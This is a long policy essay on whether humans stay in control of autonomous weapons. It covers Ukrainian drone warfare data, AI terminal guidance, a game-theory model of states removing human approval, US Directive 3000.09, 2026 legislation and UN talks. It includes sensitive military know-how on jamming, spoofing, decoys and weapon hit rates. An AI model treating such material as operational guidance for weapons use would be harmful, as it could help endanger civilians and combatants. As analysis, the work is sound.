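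Unlike a chess program, a targeting system doesn't have all the relevant information. An officer may know that a family has just moved into a building, or that a local commander is negotiating a surrender. As AI systems gain access to more of the same reports, the officer's advantage will shrink, though probably not disappear.

### What is the human for?

Lawmakers often respond to an unreliable machine by requiring a person to oversee it, on the assumption that the person will supply whatever the machine lacks. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, like those of Paul Fitts, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But a combined system has its own problems, such as handovers, boredom and misplaced trust. More than forty US government policies require human involvement or oversight in automated decisions.

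Jones reaches a similar conclusion from five legal cases outside the military, ranging from railroad safety to robocalls. Lawmakers, regulators and courts added a person to an automated process, or removed one, to protect something they valued, and often left it less protected.

Crootof and colleagues, the three law professors whose nine roles for humans DiNapoli cites, want lawmakers to decide which role a person is supposed to fill, because different roles require different things. Correcting errors requires time, skill and separate evidence, while being accountable requires real authority over the decision. Adding friction, which means slowing the process down, is incompatible with a target of 1,000 decisions an hour. Respecting the dignity of the people under attack requires someone to think about them as people, even when the machine is right.

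An officer with 72 seconds for each target can't do all of this, and a rule that only requires human approval doesn't specify which part matters most. Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system instead, including the technology's design, the people who use it and the organization around them, as governments already do for railroads and nuclear reactors.

If an officer's main job is to catch errors, a military can measure how well officers do it. It could add targets it knows to be wrong to the list, with safeguards to stop any attack on them, and count how many the officers reject. Bainbridge warned that too many artificial failures would destroy operators' trust in a system, so the test would have to use them sparingly. A few dozen over several months would still be enough to distinguish an officer who catches 80% of mistakes from one who catches 30%.

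## Whether the operator is the weak point and rivalry forces removal

Even an officer who catches 80% of a machine's mistakes can't correct them if the enemy has cut the link to the weapon or killed the officer. Adams thought this vulnerability would give militaries a reason to remove operators. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this prediction so far, because both sides depend on remotely flown drones and put great effort into jamming them and killing their pilots.

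### What jamming did to one drone team

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one team's own counts. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team that flew FPV ("first-person view") drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target.

| What happened | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
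| The drone hit its intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Russian jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered with it | At least 3% |
| Everything else, such as crashes, dead batteries and duds | About 20% |

If the jammed drones had otherwise done as well as the rest, a link that nobody could jam would have raised the hit rate from 43% to about 65%. However, some of the losses happened because commanders insisted on flying into areas where they knew Russian jammers were working.

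Jamming also hurts the side that does it, so neither army can jam everywhere all the time. Russian drones couldn't fly while the Russian jammers were on, according to Jajcay. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defense think tank RUSI, Watling (2025) warns that uncoordinated jamming inevitably disrupts friendly forces and can make an operation fail.

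A supplier can also cut a link. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX stopped Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. Russian crews had to use more conspicuous antennas, which made them easier to find and attack, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that in October, restrictions on American satellite services exposed Ukraine's dependence on them. So a military may want weapons that work without a link even if its enemy has no jammers.

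### Drones that finish the attack alone

Many Ukrainian drones can now complete an attack after losing contact with the pilot. The pilot flies the drone toward the target and marks it on the video. Software then tracks that shape from frame to frame and steers the drone into the target, even if the pilot's screen goes blank. Ukrainian companies develop the software separately from the aircraft, so units can add it to many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

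Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that these drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that Ukraine wanted them to make up at least half of its drone purchases that year, up from 0.5%. If they made up half, the average drone would hit 2 to 2.5 times as often as before.

The multiplier can't apply to a team like Jajcay's, because tripling its 43% success rate would give more than 100%. It must apply to less successful crews, or to a success rate that includes missions that never took off. Counting the missions his team had to decline lowered its rate to between 20 and 30%.

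Pilots were less enthusiastic. A Ukrainian drone commander told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots would never use the software while they still had video, because against most targets it meant "a massive reduction in effectiveness". It was most useful against targets with a regular outline, such as antennas, air defense systems and other drones. Another Ukrainian, quoted by Euromaidan Press, said it had trouble with vehicles driving over uneven ground.

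The software has probably improved since then. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), it has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. The software spread through short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range drones in 2026. The best known of the longer-range drones is the American-made Hornet, a small fixed-wing aircraft that dives into its target. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

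A Russian Telegram channel put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Russian military bloggers have no reason to promote an enemy's drone, but they may exaggerate a threat they want their army to take seriously. The Hornet can also use Starlink, so the success rate doesn't show how much the AI contributes.

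### How much of the decision is left?

A drone that pursues a truck its operator has marked is semi-autonomous under the American definition, like an air-to-air missile after launch. How much of the decision the operator still makes depends on how long the drone flies alone. The Hornet cruises at 99 kilometers an hour and has a range of 150 kilometers, according to StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026). If its operator marks a truck 400 meters away, the drone arrives about 15 seconds later. If the operator loses contact just after launch and the drone flies 150 kilometers to search a road, the operator has chosen only the road, 90 minutes before the drone gets there. The software then chooses the truck, so the human is out of the loop.

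Published accounts don't establish how often this happens. StrategyPage describes an operator who confirms which of the targets found by the AI are real. Rozouvan describes a system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this doesn't mean Ukraine lets it do all three unsupervised. A Russian security source, quoted in the same article, said most of the drones reaching Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while some of those sent at high-value targets remain under active control. When a drone flies a pre-programmed route to an oil refinery, a person has still chosen the target.

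*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a June article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final approach. Valle wrote that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. The 10,000 Hornets are therefore good evidence that a military will automate the end of an attack, but much weaker evidence that its people will stop choosing targets.

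### Hunting the pilots

Software that takes over in the last seconds of flight does not protect the pilot. In August 2024 Russia's defense minister set up Rubikon, a drone center that now has about 5,000 people, according to Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026). One of its main jobs is to intercept Ukrainian drone crews' signals and hunt down their positions, Forces News reports. It can detect operators up to 10 kilometers from the front, according to a Financial Times report relayed in prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*. In Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), a Ukrainian operator explained that pilots are targeted because, unlike drones, they are hard to replace.

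The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* counted 31 strikes in videos Rubikon published in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. The newspaper couldn't verify each strike, and the counts don't measure pilot deaths because the videos show everything Rubikon attacks, including supply vehicles, antennas and Starlink terminals. Rubikon claimed that it beat its November record by more than 40% in March 2026. Euromaidan Press reported, without naming a source, that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70% of its drone operators in a week. More credibly, Justin Bronk of RUSI wrote that deaths among Ukrainian operators rose in the summer of 2025 as Russia targeted their hiding places (Forces News).

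Ukraine does the same to Russian crews. Its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Ukrainian drones struck about 4,200 Russian pilot positions in February 2026, or 150 a day, as Kohanets reported for United24 Media. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that a Ukrainian campaign to kill Rubikon's operators had greatly reduced its effectiveness by early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Rubikon's claim of a record March. Both could be right if Rubikon had grown so fast that it hit more targets despite having less skilled crews. The institute thinks that rapid expansion has lowered the quality of Rubikon's recruits and training.

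Adams was right that operators are both critical and vulnerable, but armies have responded by adding more of them. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that Russia's drone crews and units grew past 100,000 people in the spring of 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*.

### Cables, relays and dugouts

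Armies have also found ways to keep the pilot connected. A fiber-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so nobody can jam them. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours, because it doesn't have to power a radio transmitter. Russian forces use such "sleeper drones" for ambushes along Ukrainian supply routes, according to Ukrainian military sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War.

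The cable can snag, and it tangles if the drone circles or doubles back. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, according to Jajcay. Even so, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company and once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fiber optics had turned out far more effective than AI targeting. He said that while Ukrainian industry worked on software for the last stretch of flight, Russia attached cables and scaled up. Russia responded to jamming by building a better link to the pilot, which is not what Adams expected.

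A cable doesn't hide the pilot, though. Watling found that Russian forces can detect and strike fiber-optic crews too, and that pilots who retreat from the front lose range. Most FPV kills happen within three kilometers of Ukraine's forward positions. A second drone hovering between the pilot and the attacking drone can improve the connection by relaying the signal. Satellite links allow much greater distances, as long as the supplier keeps them on.

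Digging in also protects pilots. Watling lists dug-in pilots among the hard targets that drones can't reliably destroy, because the drones carry too little explosive. Ukrainian units prefer to use laser-guided artillery shells against such targets. Brovdi's own unit has had a cumulative casualty rate of 1%, according to a profile in The Economist relayed by DroneXL (2026). The unit is elite and probably better protected than most, but the figure shows that an army can keep drone crews alive through years of heavy fighting.

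Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026), another Ukrainian account, reports that drone crews destroyed around 20 Russian radars over several months. The Russians placed jammers near the radars and attacked the launch sites, mostly without success.

### What the enemy can still attack

A weapon without an operator still has to determine its position. GMLRS, a guided rocket that nobody steers after launch, uses satellite navigation. Its hit rate in Ukraine fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming contributed to the fall, as did better Russian interception. An enemy can also *spoof* a receiver by sending it false signals so that it calculates the wrong position.

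Engineers can fix some of this. Vernon's *Fighting for Survival* reports that Russia has patched its long-range attack drones against spoofing. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers credit improved satellite navigation. These fixes improve navigation, but they don't stop a weapon from picking the wrong object once it reaches the right place.

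A drone that searches for the shape of a truck may attack a plywood decoy. People fall for decoys too, but a pilot who has watched the area all week may wonder why the truck never moves. Automatic defenses face a similar problem. Watling describes armies firing cheap, unpiloted flying bombs at valuable targets partly to reveal the air defenses around them and use up their interceptors. A defense that automatically fires at anything matching its criteria is easier to exhaust this way.

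Friendly fire may be harder to prevent. Russian and Ukrainian positions near the front are intermingled, with Russian soldiers infiltrating in groups of one to three, and both armies use many vehicles of the same Soviet designs. Recognizing a vehicle on camera therefore may not show which side it belongs to, but an operator can check by calling the unit that is supposed to be there.

An attack on the software could do more damage than either. Jamming affects the drones within its range, whereas manipulating an algorithm causes trouble in every robot that uses it, as Defense One's *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans* points out. The same article predicts that armies will attack the people a robot force can't do without, including maintenance crews, programmers and factory workers. Commanders who set the robots' orders belong on that list too.

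Removing the operator therefore moves the human weak point elsewhere. That can still be worthwhile, because a programmer in a distant city is much harder to reach than a pilot five kilometers from the front. But the death of one pilot grounds one crew, while the loss of a few programmers could stop a whole fleet from getting the updates it needs.

### Sparrow's incentive

These drawbacks might be enough to keep operators in place if each military could decide alone. Sparrow, whose main concern is who would answer for a robot's crimes, thinks rivalry would outweigh these drawbacks. He argues that weapons that need human oversight would be at a substantial disadvantage against weapons that don't, so once one nation can field weapons without it, all nations will have "a powerful incentive" to do the same. He also sees a tension in developing autonomous weapons for military reasons and then not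 letting them operate autonomously.

Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* reports that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had a similar fear in 2016. He had watched an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said, and he expected less scrupulous countries to do it.

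A simple game shows when the argument works. Two rival states each choose whether to keep human approval or remove it, and each starts with 10 points. A state that removes approval alone gains 3 points, because its weapons are faster and harder to jam, and its rival loses 5. If both remove it, neither has an advantage. Any state that removes approval also pays for the resulting accidents, such as friendly fire and attacks on the wrong targets. All these numbers are invented. If accidents cost 1 point, the results are as follows, with state A's points first:

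| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A removes approval** | 12, 5 | 9, 9 |

A does better by removing approval whether B keeps it (12 points instead of 10) or removes it (9 instead of 5). The same is true for B, so both remove approval and end up with 9 points each, although they would have had 10 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Sparrow describes.

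Raising the cost of accidents changes A's best choice:

| Cost of accidents | A's points if B keeps approval | A's points if B removes approval | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep 10, remove 12 | Keep 5, remove 9 | Remove, whatever B does |
| 4 | Keep 10, remove 9 | Keep 5, remove 6 | Do the same as B |
| 6 | Keep 10, remove 7 | Keep 5, remove 4 | Keep, whatever B does |

Below 3 points, the race to remove human approval happens. Above 5, each state keeps human approval out of self-interest and needs no treaty. Between 3 and 5, each state keeps it only if it expects the other state to do the same. An agreement would help most in this range, but it would be hard to verify, because Kendall's tank differs from one that fires back by itself only in its software, which nobody can see from outside.

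The accident penalty reflects how much a government minds accidents, so a government that cares little about foreign civilians may set it low, however many people die. A low penalty makes removing human approval more attractive, but self-guidance makes it less so. If a drone can finish its attack through jamming after a pilot has chosen the target, also removing the pilot's choice gains much less than 3 points, and falling behind loses less than 5. If both numbers fell below 1, keeping approval would be the best choice even at the lowest accident penalty in the table.

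### Machines that answer each other

Accidents could also become much worse when both sides stop requiring human approval, because their machines would react to each other. Suppose two states that are not at war station robots along their border, programmed to answer each shot with two. One robot mistakes a flare for an attack and fires once. If each reply takes two seconds, the tenth reply, 20 seconds later, is 1,024 shots. An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand what is happening would be too late to stop this, and the two governments may be at war without either having chosen it.

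Something like this has happened in finance. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% before they recovered most of the loss. The recovery began after a Chicago exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. But no one can halt two hostile armies at once, as an exchange can halt its traders.

The outcome at the border depends heavily on the rule for returning fire. Under a rule of one shot for each shot received, ten replies would add only ten shots, and a limit on the number of replies would end the exchange. Arkin argues that robots can also take the risk of waiting before they fire. Human crews can turn a false alarm into a disaster too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But people add a delay in which someone may telephone the other side, and this matters most in a standoff between nuclear powers. In Ukraine,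 where the shooting never stops, one more exchange of fire changes little, which makes the war there a poor test of the danger.

Such a danger need not make both states hold back. Suppose that in the game accidents subtract 1 point, and escalation subtracts another 5 from each state if both remove approval. Both then get 4 points instead of 9. If B has removed approval, A now does better to keep it (5 instead of 4), but if B has kept it, A still does better to remove it (12 instead of 10). Each state wants to be the only one without human approval. This is the game of chicken, in which a state gains by removing approval first and convincing the other that it won't restore it.

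### Have states raced?

The history before Ukraine doesn't look much like a race. In 2015 Harpy was still the only known weapon of its kind in service, and the United States had retired its own. When Kendall raised his fear in 2016, Army leaders objected the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian, said the Army would not compromise American values even if competitors did not share them. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had never proposed changing the policy.

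Automation has moved faster in Ukraine. Self-guidance spread from a tiny share of drones to large-scale use in about two years, and in 2024 the swarm near Bakhmut attacked soldiers in a field without anyone choosing each target. Yet even in a war for national survival, when restraint is hardest, both sides still had pilots for most of their drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that drones using machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target.

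Poor performance seems to explain this better than principle does. Watling's pilots avoided the software because it missed, and a commander who rejects it for that reason will accept it once it is accurate. Russian bloggers expected that Ukraine might be able to automate the Hornet fully between about December 2026 and March 2027. If Ukraine gains that ability and still has operators confirm each target, that will be much better evidence of restraint than anything the war has produced so far.

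## Whether written rules keep humans in control

A military that could automate every attack might still keep people in charge because its own rules require it. But Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, has never required a person to approve each attack. Many people believe that American rules do require this, and the Providence article reports that Defense Department officials have reassured worried audiences at many events that policy always requires a human in the loop.

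When the directive appeared in November 2012, its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. A weapon that works exactly as its designers intended is compatible with that aim even if nobody is watching it.

### Which weapons need approval

The directive works mainly through a special review. Three senior officials, among them the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The 2023 version exempts several kinds of weapon:

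| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: an operator selects the targets | No |
| Supervised, and defends a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects, not people | No |
| Supervised, and defends deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels by hitting objects | No |
| Autonomous, but uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming a radar | No |
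| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Yes, twice |

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

The exemptions cover Phalanx and most guided missiles. For other weapons, the directive lists the officials who must agree but does not restrict what they may approve. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Officials could approve a drone that hunts people in a city if they thought it allowed appropriate human judgment. The human decision that the directive guarantees therefore takes place in Washington, perhaps years before an attack.

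### Has the directive slowed anything?

It may have done so in its first decade, partly because people misunderstood it. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders read the review as, in practice, a barrier to autonomous systems. They were treating the directive as stricter than it was, while other officials were telling the public that it required a human in the loop.

The 2023 revision tried to clarify the review process. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the review, but no major new limits. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon meant to make autonomous weapons easier to deploy. If fear of an unclear process had been holding projects back, the revision removed that restraint.

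Nobody outside the government can tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through it or would be. They have a reason for some secrecy, since a list would show enemies what the United States was building. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, and would show whether the panel ever rejects a weapon.

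The best evidence that the rules matter is still Tan's example of weapons that policy and doctrine keep semi-autonomous, though new orders could change that.

### The June order

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". The memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that, which CSIS says is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ended on September 3, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

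Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be outdated within six months. But frequent revision also makes it easier to loosen a rule through small changes that each attract little opposition.

The order requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This could describe a human on the loop, but "corrective action" could also mean fixing the software after it has attacked the wrong target. The order doesn't require anyone to approve an attack or be able to stop one.

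Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the coming update. According to his office, he asked how it would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an American autonomous weapon to turn allies against hosting American forces. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried about the update because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

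### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do roughly that five days after Trump's order, in its draft of the annual defense bill. It took over the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Arms Control Today explains, added requirements for the weapons themselves. They would need to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
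- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

This goes further than the directive, which permits unsupervised autonomous weapons. Taken literally, the first two requirements would put a human at least on the loop of every weapon they cover, and a Harpy that nobody could recall would fail them. The bill would also write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon couldn't abolish it alone, and set up a database of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon study whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' skills, as Bainbridge's work on automation would predict.

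The committee still supports autonomous weapons. In the same draft, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposes creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. NOTUS points out that the draft also doesn't specify what counts as human judgment.

The bill's requirements also depend on testing. It would make the Pentagon's independent test office check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 weapons programs on one fast-track route. Most of those programs may not involve autonomy, but an office that already oversees so few of them is poorly equipped to take on a new and difficult kind of test.

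The rules had an uncertain future from the start. The House committee's version of the defense bill leaves much more to the Pentagon, requiring it only to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. On October 22 Congress had still not settled the matter, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong limits in the final bill.

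### A command with a deadline

The Pentagon started on the new command without waiting for the bill. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and personnel that the Army or Navy has. Hegseth wanted to link soldiers directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The military would also create career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

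A new unified command needs legislation, but the planners have prepared for not getting it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of November 30 with these dates:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Instruct the services on careers in robotics | December 4, 2026 |
| Confer with Congress on the command's powers | December 31, 2026 |
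| Send the president a nominee for commander | January 7, 2027 |
| Begin initial operations | October 1, 2027 |

If Congress doesn't pass a law, the memo adds, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

None of this changes who has to approve an autonomous weapon or an attack. A single headquarters could make oversight easier, because one commander would answer for drone programs now scattered across the services. But the change also creates a large organization whose success depends on fielding unmanned systems fast. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of scale, cost and adaptation. Officers who build careers there will have good reasons to want the review to be quick, and no comparable organization supports the review.

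### Rules the Pentagon wrote for itself

Besides the directive, the Pentagon has had five ethical principles for AI since 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last principle is closest to human control because it calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Department of Defense's public web page *Responsible AI* states that the department does not "develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with these principles.

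Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a less reassuring report on October 14, 2026. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and ways of seeing through camouflage.

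GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes part of the trouble to ordinary management problems. The office in charge of responsible AI had supported the policy since 2022 but still had too few of the right staff. GAO also recommended defining who does what in the forum meant to settle problems and how often the forum meets. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so even a well-run office would have had many to check.

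A project can depart from the guidelines without evading the directive. It might skip some documentation and still produce a safe weapon that an operator controls, and GAO did not find that anyone had fielded an autonomous weapon without the required review. Its report is better evidence that the department adopted principles faster than it hired people to apply them. In January 2026, the department adopted a strategy that put speed first.

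### Would five seconds be enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to pass a rule that is much easier to check. It would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon carried out a lethal attack. Defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt, and commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified.

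The group chose five seconds from research on how fast people take in a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of it. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. The group admits that five seconds is near the bottom of the useful range.

A driver can work out where the other cars are in seven seconds, but an officer may need to watch a man with a shovel for an hour to tell whether he is burying a mine or digging a ditch. The group's own account of the Patriot also counts against its number. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, and the group concludes that an operator can't properly process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. If so, five seconds won't usually be enough either.

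The minimum would also make no difference in most of the cases where human control has looked weakest. It exempts missile defense, where time really is short. An officer who approves targets from a list could meet it and still review 720 targets an hour. The officers who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target already took four times the minimum.

The five-second wait would matter for weapons sent out to attack on their own, such as the drones that killed soldiers near Bakhmut. Even there, its effect depends on what happens if nobody responds. If the drone can attack without an answer, one that has lost contact with its operator will wait five seconds and then attack. If it needs an answer, a human is in the loop and jamming can stop the attack. The group wants human approval to be the default, so it presumably means to require an answer, and that requirement would do far more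 than the wait to keep humans in control.

The Army has tried adding a human step before. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, it ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone deliberately made them ready. Then a tactical director ordered launchers to be made ready, apparently intending only to prepare. The system had already classified a contact as a target, so it fired automatically once the launchers were ready and shot down the American F/A-18. The crew had followed the new procedure, but the director either didn't know or didn't remember that the system would fire.

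The five seconds therefore guarantee a pause, but the group acknowledges that time is necessary but not sufficient. It also asks for training, better displays and a culture in which operators question the machine. Its strongest argument for the rule is that it would shift the burden of proof. Today a program manager who wants human approval may have to justify the delay, whereas under the rule a commander who wanted to skip approval would have to justify that to Congress. This shift would be worthwhile as long as waivers stayed rare.

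### Limits set by a supplier

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of the Maven targeting system, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today describes as unprecedented coercive actions, including labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

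Meanwhile the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war against Iran, according to press reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites. This was consistent with the disputed limit because people were still approving the targets. The limit applied to a use of Claude that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have made, and it did not address the more immediate risk of hurried approval.

Trump's June order then targeted this kind of leverage. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. They must also buy models from several suppliers, which makes it easier to replace one that refuses.

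The government has a reasonable case. In February 2026, Russian forces lost a service in the middle of a war because a company switched it off, and no military wants to be in that position. A general who breaks the law also answers to courts and elected officials, at least in principle, but voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier can change its terms whenever it likes.

But suppliers often know best where their products fail, and "any lawful use" can include uses that the law allows but a model can't perform reliably. A treaty or statute could settle what the law allows. To address reliability, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that each military AI system come with a document listing the conditions in which it has passed tests and the uses it isn't certified for. The supplier would contribute its knowledge, and the government would make the decision and answer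 for it.

The dispute shows that a supplier can attract a lot of attention by refusing, but it can't keep a human in control if its customer is determined to remove the human and has other suppliers.

### Nuclear weapons

The clearest written commitments to human decision-making cover nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of these weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would make it illegal to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

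The word "informing" matters because it covers jobs like that of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov's job was to inform the launch decision, not to make it, so a ban that covers only the decision would allow software to replace him. A leader with a few minutes to respond would then have to rely on the software alone to judge whether an attack was under way.

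The Senate draft has this gap. It also doesn't bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would do. The 2022 promise is broader but has less legal force, since a later administration can replace it.

States lose fairly little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike doesn't have to fire back within seconds, so it can wait for a person to decide, and an accident would be so terrible that every government has reason to avoid it. Neither reason applies to battlefield drones. The nuclear commitments show that rivals can agree on human control when it suits both of them, but not that they would accept a rule that put them at a disadvantage.

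### The talks at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish civilians from combatants. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The current group of experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. Even a protocol adopted there would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, so at the end of 2026 no treaty specifically required a person to approve or supervise an autonomous weapon's attacks.

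The major military powers all endorse some form of human control, but on terms that leave them plenty of room:

- **China** proposed in 2022 to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without any human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can teach itself to exceed what people expect of it.
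- **Russia** accepts that people should keep control, but holds that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what form the control takes. It opposes a new treaty.
- **Britain** requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 policy allows this to mean either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

If a weapon must have all five features to fall under China's ban, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five. Russia's position would let it approve whatever it already does. Britain's is the most workable of the three, but it would permit the six-hour search for radars just as readily as the 20-minute one.

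Many smaller states want a treaty with firmer requirements, and the UN secretary-general asked for one by 2026. These states could negotiate it outside the consensus rules, as other states did for the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of this treaty too. The treaty could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and to use alongside allies, but it would not bind the militaries developing the most capable ones.
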